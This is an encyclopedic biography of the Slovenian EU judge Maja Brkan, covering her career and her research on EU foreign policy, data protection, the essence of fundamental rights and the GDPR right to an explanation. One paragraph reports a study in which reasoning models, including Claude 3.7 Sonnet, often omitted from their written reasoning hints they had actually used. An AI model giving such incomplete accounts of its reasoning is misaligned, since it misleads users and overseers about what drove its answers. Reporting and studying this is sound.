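# Maja Brkan: EU lawyer, scholar of data protection and algorithmic decisions, and judge

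## Education, work at the Court of Justice and the Maastricht years

Maja Brkan (born 1979) is a Slovenian lawyer and a judge at the General Court of the European Union in Luxembourg, where she also acts as an advocate general. Since November 2023 she has held a chair in Digitalisation and EU Law at Maastricht University in the Netherlands.

### The courts and the law

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) consists of two courts. The upper court, called the Court of Justice, answers questions about EU law from judges in the member states and hears appeals from the lower court, according to Managing IP's *Meet the new judges at Europe's Court of Justice*. These answers are called preliminary rulings. The national judge pauses a case, sends the question to Luxembourg and then decides the case in light of the reply. The lower court, the General Court, was called the Court of First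 Instance until December 2009. It hears actions that individuals and member states bring against EU institutions, and the losing side can appeal only on a point of law, according to the encyclopedia article *General Court (European Union)*. Since October 2024 it has also given preliminary rulings in a few fields.

An advocate general is a member of one of these courts who writes a signed, public opinion on how the court should decide a case. He or she takes no part in deciding that case, and the judges are free to disagree with the opinion. Every judge and advocate general has a small office of lawyers, called chambers. A legal secretary (*référendaire* in French, the courts' working language) is a lawyer in chambers who researches and drafts for that judge or advocate general.

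Two legal texts matter for most of what Brkan has written since about 2015. The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the EU, binding since December 2009, protects private life (Article 7) and personal data (Article 8) as separate rights. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, is the EU's main law on how companies and public bodies may collect and use personal data. Brkan started out in foreign policy and came to both texts fairly late.

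### Ljubljana, New York and a doctorate on foreign policy

Brkan considered economics and Slovenian language before choosing law. In Maastricht University's interview *The right person*, she said she chose to specialise in European law because of a seminar on the subject in Copenhagen during her first year, and never seriously considered another field after that. She graduated in law from the University of Ljubljana in 2003. The law faculty gave her its J.H.H. Weiler Prize for the best research paper in EU law that year, according to her biography in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Members*.

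Brkan then spent a year at New York University, where she earned an LL.M. (a master's degree in law) in 2004. She found the teaching quite different from the more systematic course in Ljubljana, because students worked through cases and weighed arguments. Also in 2004, she earned a diploma from the Academy of European Law in Florence.

Her doctorate, again at Ljubljana, took two years. While still writing it, she got a job at the Court of Justice with Advocate General Verica Trstenjak, and she did not want to keep her waiting too long. It helped that she had a clear question and had collected much of the literature before she began. She defended the thesis in 2007, and the Slovenian lawyers' associations named her Young Lawyer of the Year.

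The subject was the EU's Common Foreign and Security Policy. Under the treaties of the time, the Union had three "pillars". The first was the European Community, which covered trade and the single market and could make law that bound the member states. The second was foreign policy, and the third was cooperation in policing and criminal justice. Governments mostly decided foreign policy by unanimity, and lawyers disagreed about whether the member states had given the Union any power in this area or had only promised to coordinate.

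In *Exploring EU Competence in CFSP* (2006), an article from her doctoral years, Brkan sorted existing views on the Union's powers in foreign and security policy into three groups. Some scholars saw the Union as a meeting place for governments, with no legal personality or powers of its own. Others saw it as a body distinct from both the member states and the Community, but disagreed on whether it had powers. A third group saw it as a single legal order with three subsystems, on which the states had conferred powers.

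Brkan objected that all three camps first decided what kind of thing the Union was and then inferred from that whether the states had given it powers. She thought a lawyer should first settle whether a power has passed to the Union, because that is one of the facts that make the Union what it is, and then build the general theory on the answer.

To settle it, she needed a test for whether states had transferred a power. She started from the work of Dan Sarooshi, a scholar of international organisations, and distinguished a formal approach, which looks for an express conferral in the treaty, from a material one, which infers the transfer from the voting rules and institutions. She found the formal approach too narrow, because states can also confer powers implicitly and in practice, and nobody had explained how express an "express" conferral must be. The EU treaty never used the word "conferral"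 for foreign policy, but it provided that the Union "shall define and implement" such a policy.

She concluded that the Union had real powers in foreign policy, which she called "convergent". Member states kept the right to act even after the Union had acted, a right they would lose under the "concurrent" powers used in other fields. The policy therefore fell between intergovernmental cooperation and supranational rule.

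The argument about the order of reasoning is good, but the two questions are harder to separate than she suggested. She uses voting rules and shared institutions as material evidence that states have conferred powers, and the third camp used the same evidence for its theory of the Union as a single legal order. A critic could fairly reply that the two sides differ mainly in what they call the conclusion.

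The rest of the article discussed how to make the policy work, and Brkan was sceptical of simple solutions. One existing device was constructive abstention, which let a government abstain from a decision and not apply it, while the decision still committed the Union. Brkan wrote to the Council, the body where the governments meet, and its information service confirmed in May 2006 that no state had ever used the device in foreign policy. She doubted that it would help in the hardest disputes, because a government with vital interests at stake would veto the decision instead.

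Other commentators feared that governments would abstain to avoid paying. Brkan examined the treaty's financing rules and concluded that the risk was more limited. An abstaining state could avoid paying for a military or defence operation, but everything else was normally paid for from the common budget.

For the near term, she preferred to give willing groups of states more room to go ahead. If the Union was to become a political union, it would later need majority voting and concurrent powers. She opposed a single European foreign policy that would leave the member states with none of their own.

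Brkan has said that she turned her doctoral thesis into a book. The book is almost certainly *Pravne razsežnosti zunanje politike EU* (*Legal Aspects of EU Foreign Policy*), a 351-page monograph in Slovenian published in Ljubljana by GV Založba in 2009. Libraries in Slovenia file it under foreign policy, security policy and the judiciary.

The Treaty of Lisbon took effect on 1 December 2009 and abolished the pillars, so the framework in which she had developed her argument disappeared within the year. In 2006 she had written that one drawback of majority voting was that an outvoted state could not challenge a foreign policy decision in court. She returned to the Court's role in a later chapter, *The Role of the European Court of Justice*. The treaties still expressly excluded foreign policy from the Court's jurisdiction, but Brkan argued that the Lisbon changes could give it a significantly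 larger part in shaping that policy.

### Luxembourg, 2004 to 2013

Brkan first worked at the CJEU before her doctorate, as a lawyer-linguist in 2004 and 2005. Slovenian had become one of the courts' languages when Slovenia joined the EU in May 2004. Lawyer-linguists are trained lawyers who translate judgments, opinions and other case documents. In 2005 she was a trainee in the chambers of Aindrias Ó Caoimh, the Irish judge at the Court of Justice. She then returned to Slovenia for a traineeship at the Court of Appeal in Ljubljana, which lasted into 2006.

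She returned in 2007 to join Trstenjak. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Entry into office of a new member of the General Court* (2021) lists three posts over the next six years. Brkan was a legal assistant in Trstenjak's chambers from 2007 to 2008, a legal secretary there from 2008 to 2011, and then legal secretary to Judge Marko Ilešič until 2013. University biographies tend to describe these years as a single post.

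Trstenjak, also Slovenian, had been secretary-general of her country's government in 2000. She was a judge at the Court of First Instance from 2004 to 2006 and then an advocate general at the Court of Justice until 2012, according to Academia Europaea's *Verica Trstenjak*.

Her cases ranged widely, and several concerned copyright. *SCF Consorzio Fonografici* concerned whether a dentist who plays recorded music in the surgery owes the performers and record producers a fee, and *Phonographic Performance (Ireland)* raised a similar question about hotel bedrooms. *Idryma Typou*, a Greek case about the liability of shareholders in media companies, depended on the distinction between the freedom to set up a business abroad and the free movement of capital, two of the single market's freedoms.

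Working for a judge differs from working for an advocate general, who signs an opinion alone and can argue a personal view at length. Judges issue a judgment as a panel, deliberating in secret and publishing no dissents, and one of them, the judge-rapporteur, prepares the draft. Ilešič was judge-rapporteur in several trade mark cases, including *Interflora* (2011), which concerned companies that buy a competitor's name as a search-engine keyword to show their own advertisements.

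None of these opinions and judgments can be attributed to Brkan, because legal secretaries work in confidence and an outsider cannot tell who in chambers drafted what. The six years certainly gave her a close knowledge of how the Court reasons, which she used in a textbook before she left.

### A textbook for Slovenian lawyers

Brkan and Trstenjak wrote *Pravo EU* (*EU Law*), published in 2012, which covers constitutional, procedural and commercial EU law in about 840 pages. In their preface, part of GV Založba's front matter (*Spremna beseda*), they write that Slovenian lawyers could buy specialised studies and general works on EU law from before the Lisbon Treaty, but little written since then that covered the main fields systematically in one volume.

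The authors also hoped that the worked examples would help Slovenian judges frame questions for preliminary rulings, and that more such questions would follow. They wanted Slovenian advocates to know the Luxembourg procedures well enough to win clients who would otherwise hire large firms in Brussels, London or Paris.

The book covers the history and institutions of the EU, its sources of law and its court procedures. It then covers the single market, competition, public procurement, tax and monetary union. One section discusses conflicts between the market freedoms and fundamental rights, and another describes the office of the European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how the EU institutions use personal data. A chapter on Slovenia explains how the country changed its constitution in order to join. The annexes include a form for complaining to the European Commission about a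 member state that breaks EU law.

Koen Lenaerts, then a judge at the Court of Justice, wrote the book's foreword. Brkan and Trstenjak asked him because he had presided over the panel in *Detiček*, the first request for a preliminary ruling from a Slovenian court, and had read out the judgment in Slovenian in December 2009. Lenaerts, who as a colleague was likely to be favourable, called their critical assessment of the case law "enlightening" and credited it to their inside knowledge of the Court. Maastricht University's *Brkan, M (Maja)*, a staff profile from before she became a judge, describes the book as one of the core textbooks on EU law in Slovenian.

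### Maastricht, 2013 to 2021

In 2013 Brkan left Luxembourg to become an assistant professor of EU law at Maastricht University. She had applied to two Dutch universities and knew of Maastricht only from the treaty named after it. The university uses problem-based learning, in which small groups of students work through a problem with a tutor. To Brkan, this felt like a mixture of her Slovenian and American training. She became an associate professor in 2018.

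She began as a generalist, coordinating the course European Union Law: Foundations at Maastricht and at Hasselt University in Belgium, and another on the law of the European institutions at University College Maastricht. She also tutored students in competition law, the internal market, external relations and advanced European law. The students she coached for the European Law Moot Court, a competition in which teams argue an invented case before judges, came first in 2013/14 and second the year after.

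Privacy gradually became her main subject. In 2015, a year before the EU adopted the GDPR, she became an associate editor of the *European Data Protection Law Review*, then a new journal. She held that post until 2021 and then moved to the journal's editorial board. By the end of the decade she was coordinating Maastricht's Privacy course. Her articles on data protection and algorithmic decisions also date from this period.

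She did research stays at the European University Institute in Florence in 2016 and 2018, at Berkeley and the Autonomous University of Barcelona in 2019, and back in Ljubljana in 2020. That year she also joined the editorial board of *EU Law Live*, an online platform for news and analysis of EU law.

She was also associate director of the Maastricht Centre for European Law, a research centre in the faculty, from 2017 to 2020, and sat on the university's examination board from 2018 to 2020. From 2013 to 2019 she was on the council of the European Law Institute, an association of lawyers that drafts proposals for improving European law.

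In 2021 she became coordinator of the Advanced Master in Privacy, Cybersecurity and Data Management at the university's European Centre on Privacy and Cybersecurity. She held the post only briefly, because she took office as a judge at the General Court that July.

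## Research on data protection as a fundamental right

The Charter makes the protection of personal data a fundamental right, so the Court of Justice can strike down EU laws that violate it and can read ordinary data protection rules broadly to give it effect. The Court was already doing both when Brkan took up the subject. She studied how far the right should extend and whether any part of it can never be restricted. She also studied where people can sue, and which country's law applies, when a company in another country misuses their data.

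### How far the right extends

In *The Unstoppable Expansion of EU Fundamental Right to Data Protection* (2016), Brkan described how the Court and the EU legislator kept widening the right's scope, and how it was gaining weight against other rights and interests. The right also mattered more and more to companies outside Europe, and the GDPR would extend it further. Brkan asked whether this growth could go too far and upset the balance among fundamental rights as a whole. Her subtitle, *Little Shop of Horrors?*, refers to the film and musical about a small plant that grows into a man-eater.

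She criticised one of the expansive judgments, *Google Spain* (2014), in *Data Protection and Conflict-of-laws* (2016). The Data Protection Directive of 1995, the GDPR's predecessor, covered data processing "in the context of the activities" of a company's establishment in a member state. Google ran its search engine from California, and its Spanish subsidiary only sold advertising. The Court held that Spanish data protection law applied anyway, because the advertising paid for the search engine.

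Brkan accepted that this might be the right answer for Google, but doubted that the scope of data protection law should depend on how a search engine earns its money. A non-profit search engine with no advertising also processes personal data, and on the Court's reasoning it might escape this rule. She also objected that the Court had required the subsidiary to direct its activity at people in the country where it is based, a condition with no basis in the text. She acknowledged, however, that the Court had only endorsed one of three readings that the Spanish judges had put to it.

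Later judgments fit her description of an expanding right. The legal scholar Orla Lynskey, who cited Brkan's word "unstoppable" in *Delivering Data Protection* (2020), discussed a case about a website that had embedded Facebook code. The question was whether the site's owner was a "controller", the party that decides why and how to process personal data and carries the main legal duties. Advocate General Michal Bobek asked, "Will effective protection be enhanced if everyone is made responsible for ensuring it?" The Court still held the owner jointly responsible for collecting the data and sending it to Facebook. While Brkan feared for the other rights, Lynskey's main worry was that data protection itself would turn into paperwork that legitimised exploitative business models.

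The word "unstoppable" now looks too strong. In September 2025 the Court confirmed that replacing names with codes can make data less personal under the law. The European Commission then proposed to narrow the GDPR's definition of personal data, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission amends GDPR to authorise wider use of personal data*.

### The essence of a right

Article 52(1) of the Charter sets the conditions for restricting a right. Its first sentence requires any restriction to have a basis in law and to "respect the essence" of the right. Its second sentence requires the restriction to be proportionate, which means it must be necessary to serve an aim that the EU recognises or to protect the rights of others. In practice, a court weighs the right against the reason for restricting it.

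The idea that rights have an untouchable core comes from the German constitution of 1949, whose drafters wanted to stop a future parliament from hollowing out rights as the Nazis had done. Spain and Portugal copied it, and the Court of Justice was already using a similar phrase in the 1970s, but none of this settled what the core of a right is.

In *The Concept of Essence of Fundamental Rights in the EU Legal Order* (2018), Brkan argued that respecting the essence of a right is a separate requirement from proportionality. She pointed out that Article 52(1) puts the two requirements in separate sentences, and that the Court had treated essence as a separate matter since its early case law. Many scholars disagree and think the concept adds nothing. The German legal theorist Robert Alexy and the Israeli judge Aharon Barak held that a violation of essence is a very disproportionate restriction,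 so the proportionality test will catch it anyway. In *The Essence of the Fundamental Rights to Privacy and Data Protection* (2019), Brkan added that the purpose of essence is to provide an extra safeguard against extreme violations for which no justification exists.

Her test for a breach follows from this separation:

1. Essence and proportionality are different requirements, and a court cannot use one to measure the other.
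2. Proportionality applies whenever there is a legitimate reason for the restriction. The court weighs that reason against the right and finds the restriction justified or unjustified.
3. No reason can justify a breach of essence. If there is a legitimate reason to weigh, the case therefore belongs under proportionality, however serious the interference.
4. A breach of essence must also threaten the right's existence, either for everybody or for a particular person or group. A restriction that leaves people able to exercise the right does not reach the core.

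A court should therefore find a breach only if the measure calls the right itself into question and no overriding reason supports it. One of Brkan's examples is a deadline for appeals so short that no reasonable person could meet it. Another is a state that takes the vote away from all women because they supposedly threaten democracy, which is not a legitimate reason. Absolute rights, such as the prohibition of torture, consist entirely of their core, so a court only has to decide whether the conduct counts as torture.

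Brkan presented the work in April 2018 at a Brussels Privacy Hub debate with two data protection specialists, Christopher Docksey and Christopher Kuner. Drechsler wrote up the debate for the Hub. The 2019 version of the test also covers a measure that makes a right "impossible to exercise", and Brkan thanked Docksey for the wording.

The test seems unlikely to change the result of a case, though. A restriction with no legitimate aim already fails proportionality, so any law that breaches essence on Brkan's definition would be invalid without the essence test. Brkan shows from the Charter's text that its drafters wanted two requirements, but not that the two lead to different outcomes. The legislator does, however, learn from a breach of essence that narrowing the measure cannot save it.

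### Three judgments on surveillance and passenger data

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court annulled a directive that made telephone and internet companies store metadata, which is information about a communication such as its time, its duration and the user's address. The Court found the directive disproportionate, but it found no breach of the essence of privacy because the authorities could not learn what people had said or written.

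Brkan disagreed with the Court's use of access to content as the test for whether a measure breaches the essence of a right. Under her own test, even access to content would not have done so, because fighting serious crime is a legitimate reason that the Court could weigh. She also doubted that content is always more revealing than metadata. Calls to certain doctors can expose an illness, and location data can show where someone worships. The Court itself accepted in *Tele2 Sverige* (2016) that a profile built from metadata is no less sensitive than content, but it kept the same test.

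Brkan also objected to the Court's treatment of the separate right to data protection. The Court found the essence of that right intact because the directive required some data security measures. Article 8 of the Charter does not mention data security, and Brkan saw no reason why minimum technical safeguards should decide a constitutional question.

In *Schrems* (2015), the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems challenged transfers of Facebook data to the United States under Safe Harbour, a set of privacy principles that American companies could sign up to. Edward Snowden's leaks had shown that US intelligence agencies had access to such data. The Court held that general access to the content of communications breached the essence of the right to privacy, and that the lack of any legal remedy breached the essence of the right to effective judicial protection.

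Brkan agreed with the Court about remedies. People had no way to see, correct or delete their data, so the right to a remedy did not exist for them, and she saw no overriding reason that could justify this. She disagreed about privacy, because US national security was a possible justification that the Court could have weighed. She suspected that the Court had relied on essence to avoid weighing a foreign country's security against a European right. She would have called the surveillance a particularly serious interference with privacy, rather than a breach of its essence.

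Her two answers are hard to reconcile. The United States could cite national security to justify keeping people out of court as well as reading their messages, since open litigation can expose secret surveillance. If that justification means that reading messages does not breach the essence of the right to privacy, it is not obvious why keeping people out of court would breach the essence of the right to a remedy.

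*Opinion 1/15* (2017) was about a draft agreement to send airline passenger records to Canada, including names, travel dates, payment details and baggage information. The Court found that several provisions went further than was strictly necessary to fight terrorism and serious crime. It found no breach of the essence of privacy, because the records revealed only certain aspects of a person's life, mainly air travel between Canada and the EU. It also found no breach of the essence of data protection, because the agreement limited the purposes of processing and included security rules.

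Brkan objected that the Court was now judging essence by how much information the authorities obtain, whereas it had earlier judged it by content. Under her own test, only proportionality matters in this case, because preventing terrorism is a legitimate aim. She also rejected the idea that breaking any rule listed in Article 8, such as the rule that data must serve specified purposes, automatically breaches the essence of data protection. If it did, almost every violation would breach the essence.

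Later case law partly matches Brkan's position. In its second *Schrems* judgment (2020), on Safe Harbour's successor, the Court of Justice found the surveillance disproportionate and referred to the essence of a right only when discussing the missing remedies, which is roughly the division Brkan had proposed. But in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), on the EU's own passenger data law, it again reasoned that the records covered only certain aspects of private life. In *Latombe v Commission* (2025), the General Court dismissed a challenge to the latest transatlantic arrangement. That dispute was about whether the American review body that had since been set up was independent enough. The Court of Justice does not cite scholars in its judgments, so nobody can say whether Brkan's articles influenced them.

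### Which courts, and whose law

Regulation 1215/2012 determines which EU country's courts can hear a civil claim. Claimants normally have to sue in the defendant's home country, which limits the practical value of their rights if they live elsewhere. The regulation has special sections for consumers, employees and insurance customers, but none for people whose data a company has misused. In *Data protection and European private international law* (2015), Brkan proposed adding such a section.

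The choice of law was just as confusing. Facebook's terms of service specified German law for its German users. But when a German data protection authority took action against the company, an administrative court in Schleswig-Holstein held that German data protection law did not apply. The court applied Irish law because Facebook's Irish subsidiary processed the data, while its German subsidiary only did marketing. A user could thus have a contract under German law and data protection under Irish law, with no indication of this in the terms.

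Brkan wanted the legislator to amend both the 1995 directive and the GDPR to clarify how data protection rules relate to the general rules on applicable law, and whether a company can choose the applicable law in its standard terms. The GDPR removed much of the problem by giving all member states the same basic law, but states can still add their own rules, for example on health data, so the question of which state's extra rules apply remains.

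The GDPR also met part of her demand on jurisdiction. People can now sue in the country where they live or where the company has an establishment. Because the EU put this rule in the GDPR rather than in Regulation 1215/2012, lawyers disagree over whether it replaces the general rules in that regulation or adds to them. Lundstedt examines this question in *International Jurisdiction over Cross-border Private Enforcement Actions under the GDPR*. The European Commission (2026) plans to propose amendments to Regulation 1215/2012 in late 2027, which could settle the question.

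### Digital technology and elections

Around 2019, Brkan's research widened to how digital technology affects fundamental rights in general. After a workshop in Maastricht in January 2020, she and Valentina Golunova, then a doctoral student there, wrote a policy brief, *EU Fundamental Rights and Digitalisation*, with seven recommendations for the EU legislator. Several resemble laws the EU later passed, though many others were asking for similar things.

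| Recommendation | What EU law did later |
|---|---|
| Limit automated removal of online content, with human oversight and a right to contest removals | The Digital Services Act (2022) lets users complain and bars platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone |
| Make media companies open about their use of AI | The AI Act (2024) requires labels on some AI-generated text, with an exception for text under human editorial control |
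| Create a right to an explanation and reconsider the grounds of discrimination | Article 86 of the AI Act creates such a right for some decisions; the Charter's list of grounds is unchanged |
| Protect elections against political microtargeting | A 2024 regulation restricts targeted political advertising |
| Say when judges may use software that predicts case outcomes | The AI Act puts strict duties on some AI tools for judges, but does not list permitted types of case |
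| Consider applying Charter rights directly against private companies | No general law; the courts decide right by right |
| Put binding duties on companies that use digital tools | The Digital Services Act and the AI Act both do this |

In a 2019 article on AI and democracy, Brkan wrote about political microtargeting, the use of personal data to show different voters different advertisements. She returned to data-driven campaigns in a 2020 special issue of the *Maastricht Journal of European and Comparative Law* on fundamental rights and digitalisation, which she edited with Monica Claes and Clara Rauchegger.

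Brkan and Golunova doubted that transparency would be enough, because voters who know who paid for an advertisement may still be swayed by it. A right to opt out has a similar weakness, because most people keep the default settings and those who change them probably know the risks already. Brkan and Golunova thought a ban on profiling voters could be the most effective solution, as long as it respected political parties' freedom of expression.

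They considered two versions of the ban. The narrower one would cover profiling based on sensitive data, such as religion or health. The broader one would cover any profiling that could reveal a voter's political views, even if it inferred them from a date of birth, home address and circle of friends. The 2024 regulation is closer to the narrower version. It prohibits profiling with sensitive data for online political advertising and allows other targeting only with the voter's explicit consent.

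## Research on automated decisions and the right to an explanation

Banks, employers and tax offices profile people much as political parties do. They may use the results to refuse a loan, reject a job applicant or pick someone for an audit, sometimes without any human looking at the case. Article 22 of the GDPR is the main EU rule on such decisions. Brkan's longest study of it is *Do Algorithms Rule the World?*, which she presented as a draft at a Technology Policy Institute conference on the economics of AI in February 2018 and published in a law journal in January 2019.

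### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people a "right not to be subject to" a decision that is based solely on automated processing, if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment software that works without human intervention.

Brkan agreed with the legal scholars Isak Mendoza and Lee Bygrave that the article is a prohibition, although the word "right" suggests that a person has to claim it. On this reading, companies and authorities must comply even if nobody complains. If people had to claim the right, a bank could take fully automated decisions about every customer who kept silent, and those customers would not get the safeguards that the GDPR attaches to permitted decisions. It would also be unclear whether invoking the right stopped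 the decision altogether or only brought in a human.

"Solely" is the easiest word in Article 22 to get around, because a company can have an employee sign off whatever the computer proposes. Brkan argued that a decision approved this way still falls under the article, and that the employee has to assess the substance of the case and use the machine only as support. She did not say how a regulator would tell a real assessment from a quick signature, which is the hard part in practice.

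Another way around Article 22, which seems to cover only decisions about an individual, is to make decisions about groups. The police may send more patrols to one neighbourhood, or a shop may charge a higher price to everyone in a certain income bracket. Brkan proposed treating a group decision as a bundle of individual ones, since companies could otherwise escape the prohibition by deciding collectively whenever possible. This works well for the shop, which needs to know which bracket a customer is in, but less well for the patrols, because the police can plan them from anonymous crime statistics and the GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. Brkan replied that big data makes it much easier to re-identify people, though this depends on the data.

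She was less certain about targeted advertising. An advertisement might significantly affect someone whose purchases it shapes, but hardly someone who ignores it. Testing how each person responded to an advertisement would be extremely complicated, so she suggested asking how it would affect an average consumer.

Article 22(2) allows automated decisions in three situations: the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Brkan compared the result to a Swiss cheese with giant holes. German law, for instance, already allowed some automated decisions on insurance claims. But she insisted that consent to cookies is not consent to a decision based on the resulting profile.

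Brkan's own reading widens the exception for automated decisions that are "necessary" for a contract. A lender has to assess risk before it grants a loan, but it does not have to do so by computer, so on a strict reading an automated assessment would almost never be necessary. Brkan thought this would make the exception useless, and proposed that an automated assessment should qualify if it enables the contract. Nearly any online lender or insurer could meet that test. Many automated decisions will therefore be lawful on her account, which makes the safeguards very important.

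### The argument for a right to an explanation

Article 22(3) lists three minimum safeguards for decisions based on a contract or consent: the person can obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The GDPR mentions an explanation only in Recital 71, which is part of the preamble and not binding by itself.

Brkan derived the right from several provisions read together:

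1. Article 22(3) lets people contest an automated decision.
2. Nobody can contest the substance of a decision without knowing at least which data went into it and the grounds for it. Without an explanation, the right to contest would be an "empty shell".
3. Articles 13, 14 and 15 oblige whoever controls the data to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. To be of use in contesting a decision, this information has to go beyond what people receive about any other processing of their data.
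4. Recital 71 includes an explanation of the decision among the safeguards. The Court of Justice regularly uses recitals to resolve ambiguities, as long as the result does not contradict the binding text.
5. There is no contradiction here. Article 22(3) requires "at least" the three safeguards, which leaves room for a fourth.
6. The Court has combined provisions in this way before. In *Google Spain* it built the "right to be forgotten" out of two other rights in the 1995 directive.

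Brkan concluded that people have a right to learn the reasons for an automated decision after it is made. If the Court rejected this as a general right, she wanted it at least for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, where bias is a particular danger. In the abstract of the published version (Brkan 2019), she cared less about the label "right to explanation" than about the duty to give reasons. She was also worried that the parallel EU directive on police and criminal justice data did not seem to let people learn the reasons for a decision.

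Ideally, the explanation would cover the input data, the factors that influenced the decision, their relative importance, and a reasonable account in words of why the decision was made. For complex systems, Brkan expected people to get only the account in words.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi had argued the opposite in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general, which a company can give in advance, from an explanation of why it reached a particular result. In their view, the GDPR requires only the first. Articles 13 and 14 apply around the time a company collects the data, usually before there is a decision to explain, and Article 15 uses the same words. The legislator also considered putting a right to an explanation in the binding text but left it out.

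Brkan instead saw the recital as a compromise between those who wanted the right and those who did not, which left the final decision to the Court. The drafting history does not settle this, since a legislator that moves a right from an article to a recital may equally have meant to deny it. Her second step is much stronger. Wachter and her colleagues could answer that the GDPR gives people only a weak right to contest decisions, but then it is hard to see what that right is for.

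Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale made a more practical objection in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017). They thought that the right, even if it exists, was probably a poor remedy, because machine-learning systems are hard to explain in terms that help the person affected, and most people have neither the time nor the expertise to pursue an explanation. They put more hope in duties that do not depend on individual complaints, such as assessing a system's risks before using it. Brkan's legal argument does not resolve this objection, but in her next article she took up the technical difficulty of explaining such systems.

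### Methods of explanation and their limits

In 2018 Brkan wrote that it was close to impossible to explain the decision of a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal values. In 2020 she returned to the problem in an article with the computer scientist Grégory Bonnet.

They used university admissions as an example. One program averages each applicant's school marks, ranks the applicants and admits those at the top. Anyone can explain a rejection by pointing out that the admitted applicants had higher averages. Another program uses a neural network that has learned to pick out the best students from their full school records. No human has chosen how it combines the marks or where it sets the cutoff, so nobody can explain a rejection by pointing to a rule.

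A partial explanation may not help much either. If the university tells an applicant that her chances of success were lower than other students' and that her humanities marks were below a threshold, she still does not know how the program estimated her chances or where the threshold came from. Brkan and Bonnet therefore wanted a complete explanation to cover each stage, from the raw data to the final decision.

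They compared three families of methods:

| Method | How it works | Main limits | Trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | An expert analyses the code or specification to establish general properties, such as "this program never lends to anyone below a certain income" | Unsuitable for neural networks, whose behaviour depends on learned values; does not give reasons for a single decision | A serious obstacle, because the expert needs the code or specification |
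| Black-box | Another program varies the inputs and observes how the result changes | Links inputs to outputs but cannot explain the stages in between | Mostly avoidable, because nobody needs the code |
| Self-explaining | The system produces its own reasons, such as "you ranked 211th and we have 200 places" | Developers must design the system for this, which the law can hardly force them to do; works best with logical rules | A small obstacle |

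For neural networks, this leaves mainly black-box testing. One version looks for the main factors behind a particular decision. Another produces counterfactuals, which show what would have to change for the applicant to get in. Brkan and Bonnet thought both suited the GDPR because an ordinary person can understand them and use them to contest a decision. They also knew of no general proof that explanation is impossible, so the 2020 article is more hopeful than the 2018 draft.

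An explanation can be easy to understand and still be wrong. Brkan and Bonnet gave the example of two small robots that William Grey Walter built in 1948. Each drove towards light and carried a lamp that switched off when its sensor detected light. In front of a mirror, the lamps flashed and the robots jittered, and Walter described them as dancing when they recognised themselves. Anyone who explains a system only from its behaviour can make the same mistake.

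Systems that explain their own decisions can also have this problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time. DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. These models differ from the logic-based systems that Bonnet and Brkan had in mind, but a bank that gave such reasoning to a customer could easily leave out what had decided the case.

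Brkan was less worried about trade secrets than many companies were. She thought a company could name the main factor behind a decision without revealing its algorithm, and that a court could examine the algorithm itself if everyone involved kept it confidential. EU law also allows people to find out how a publicly available product works by testing it. State secrets are a harder problem. A tax authority, for example, will not disclose how it selects people for audits, and Brkan accepted that courts would have to weigh secrecy against the person's rights case by case. But she and Bonnet warned that an authority's wish to keep an algorithm secret does not make the algorithm classified information.

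Brkan and Bonnet also pointed out that the GDPR applies only to personal data, a gap that no method of explanation can fill. A self-driving car on an icy road may use only data about the weather, the road surface, its tyre grip and the distance to other vehicles. If it misjudges the braking distance and injures a passenger, the GDPR gives no right to an explanation, even though the effect on the passenger is significant. They wanted the right to depend on the effect of a decision, whatever data it uses.

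### What the Court of Justice decided

The Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). By then Brkan was a judge at the General Court, and she did not sit in that case or in the one that followed in 2025.

The first case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is better known as *SCHUFA*, after a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told the woman her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

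The Court held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle and that people do not have to invoke it, as Brkan had argued. It also held that the score itself is a "decision" if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

Brkan's test for rubber-stamping would have started with whether the bank employee really assessed the application. The Court looked one step earlier, at the agency. Both approaches stop companies from using a nominal human decision to avoid the rules. The Court's is more practical because the bank usually does not know how the agency calculated the score, so a customer who could turn only to the bank would learn very little. The judgment did not deal with group decisions, so it did not test her proposal to treat them as bundles.

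AlgoSoc (2024), a Dutch research programme on algorithms, noted that *SCHUFA* did not settle what information people can demand. The Court settled that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her uncreditworthy. But the information she received from the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, suggested that her credit was very good.

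The Court found that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated procedure worked and of its result. In reasoning that closely resembles Brkan's, it said that people cannot effectively contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it, and that Recital 71 confirms they should get an explanation. Wachter and her colleagues were right that Articles 13, 14 and 15 belong together, but the Court drew the opposite conclusion from those articles.

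The CJEU did not agree with Brkan on every point, however. She had wanted to add the explanation to the safeguards in Article 22(3), reading the words "at least" as leaving room for more. The court instead placed it in Article 15, the general right of access to one's data. People therefore have to ask for it, and any restriction on access requests can also restrict the explanation.

The Court also described the content of the explanation differently. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because most people could not follow either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual, one of the methods Brkan and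 Bonnet had recommended. It may give a person less than Brkan's ideal list, which included the relative importance of each factor. But the Court was stricter about complexity, which does not release a company from its duty to explain.

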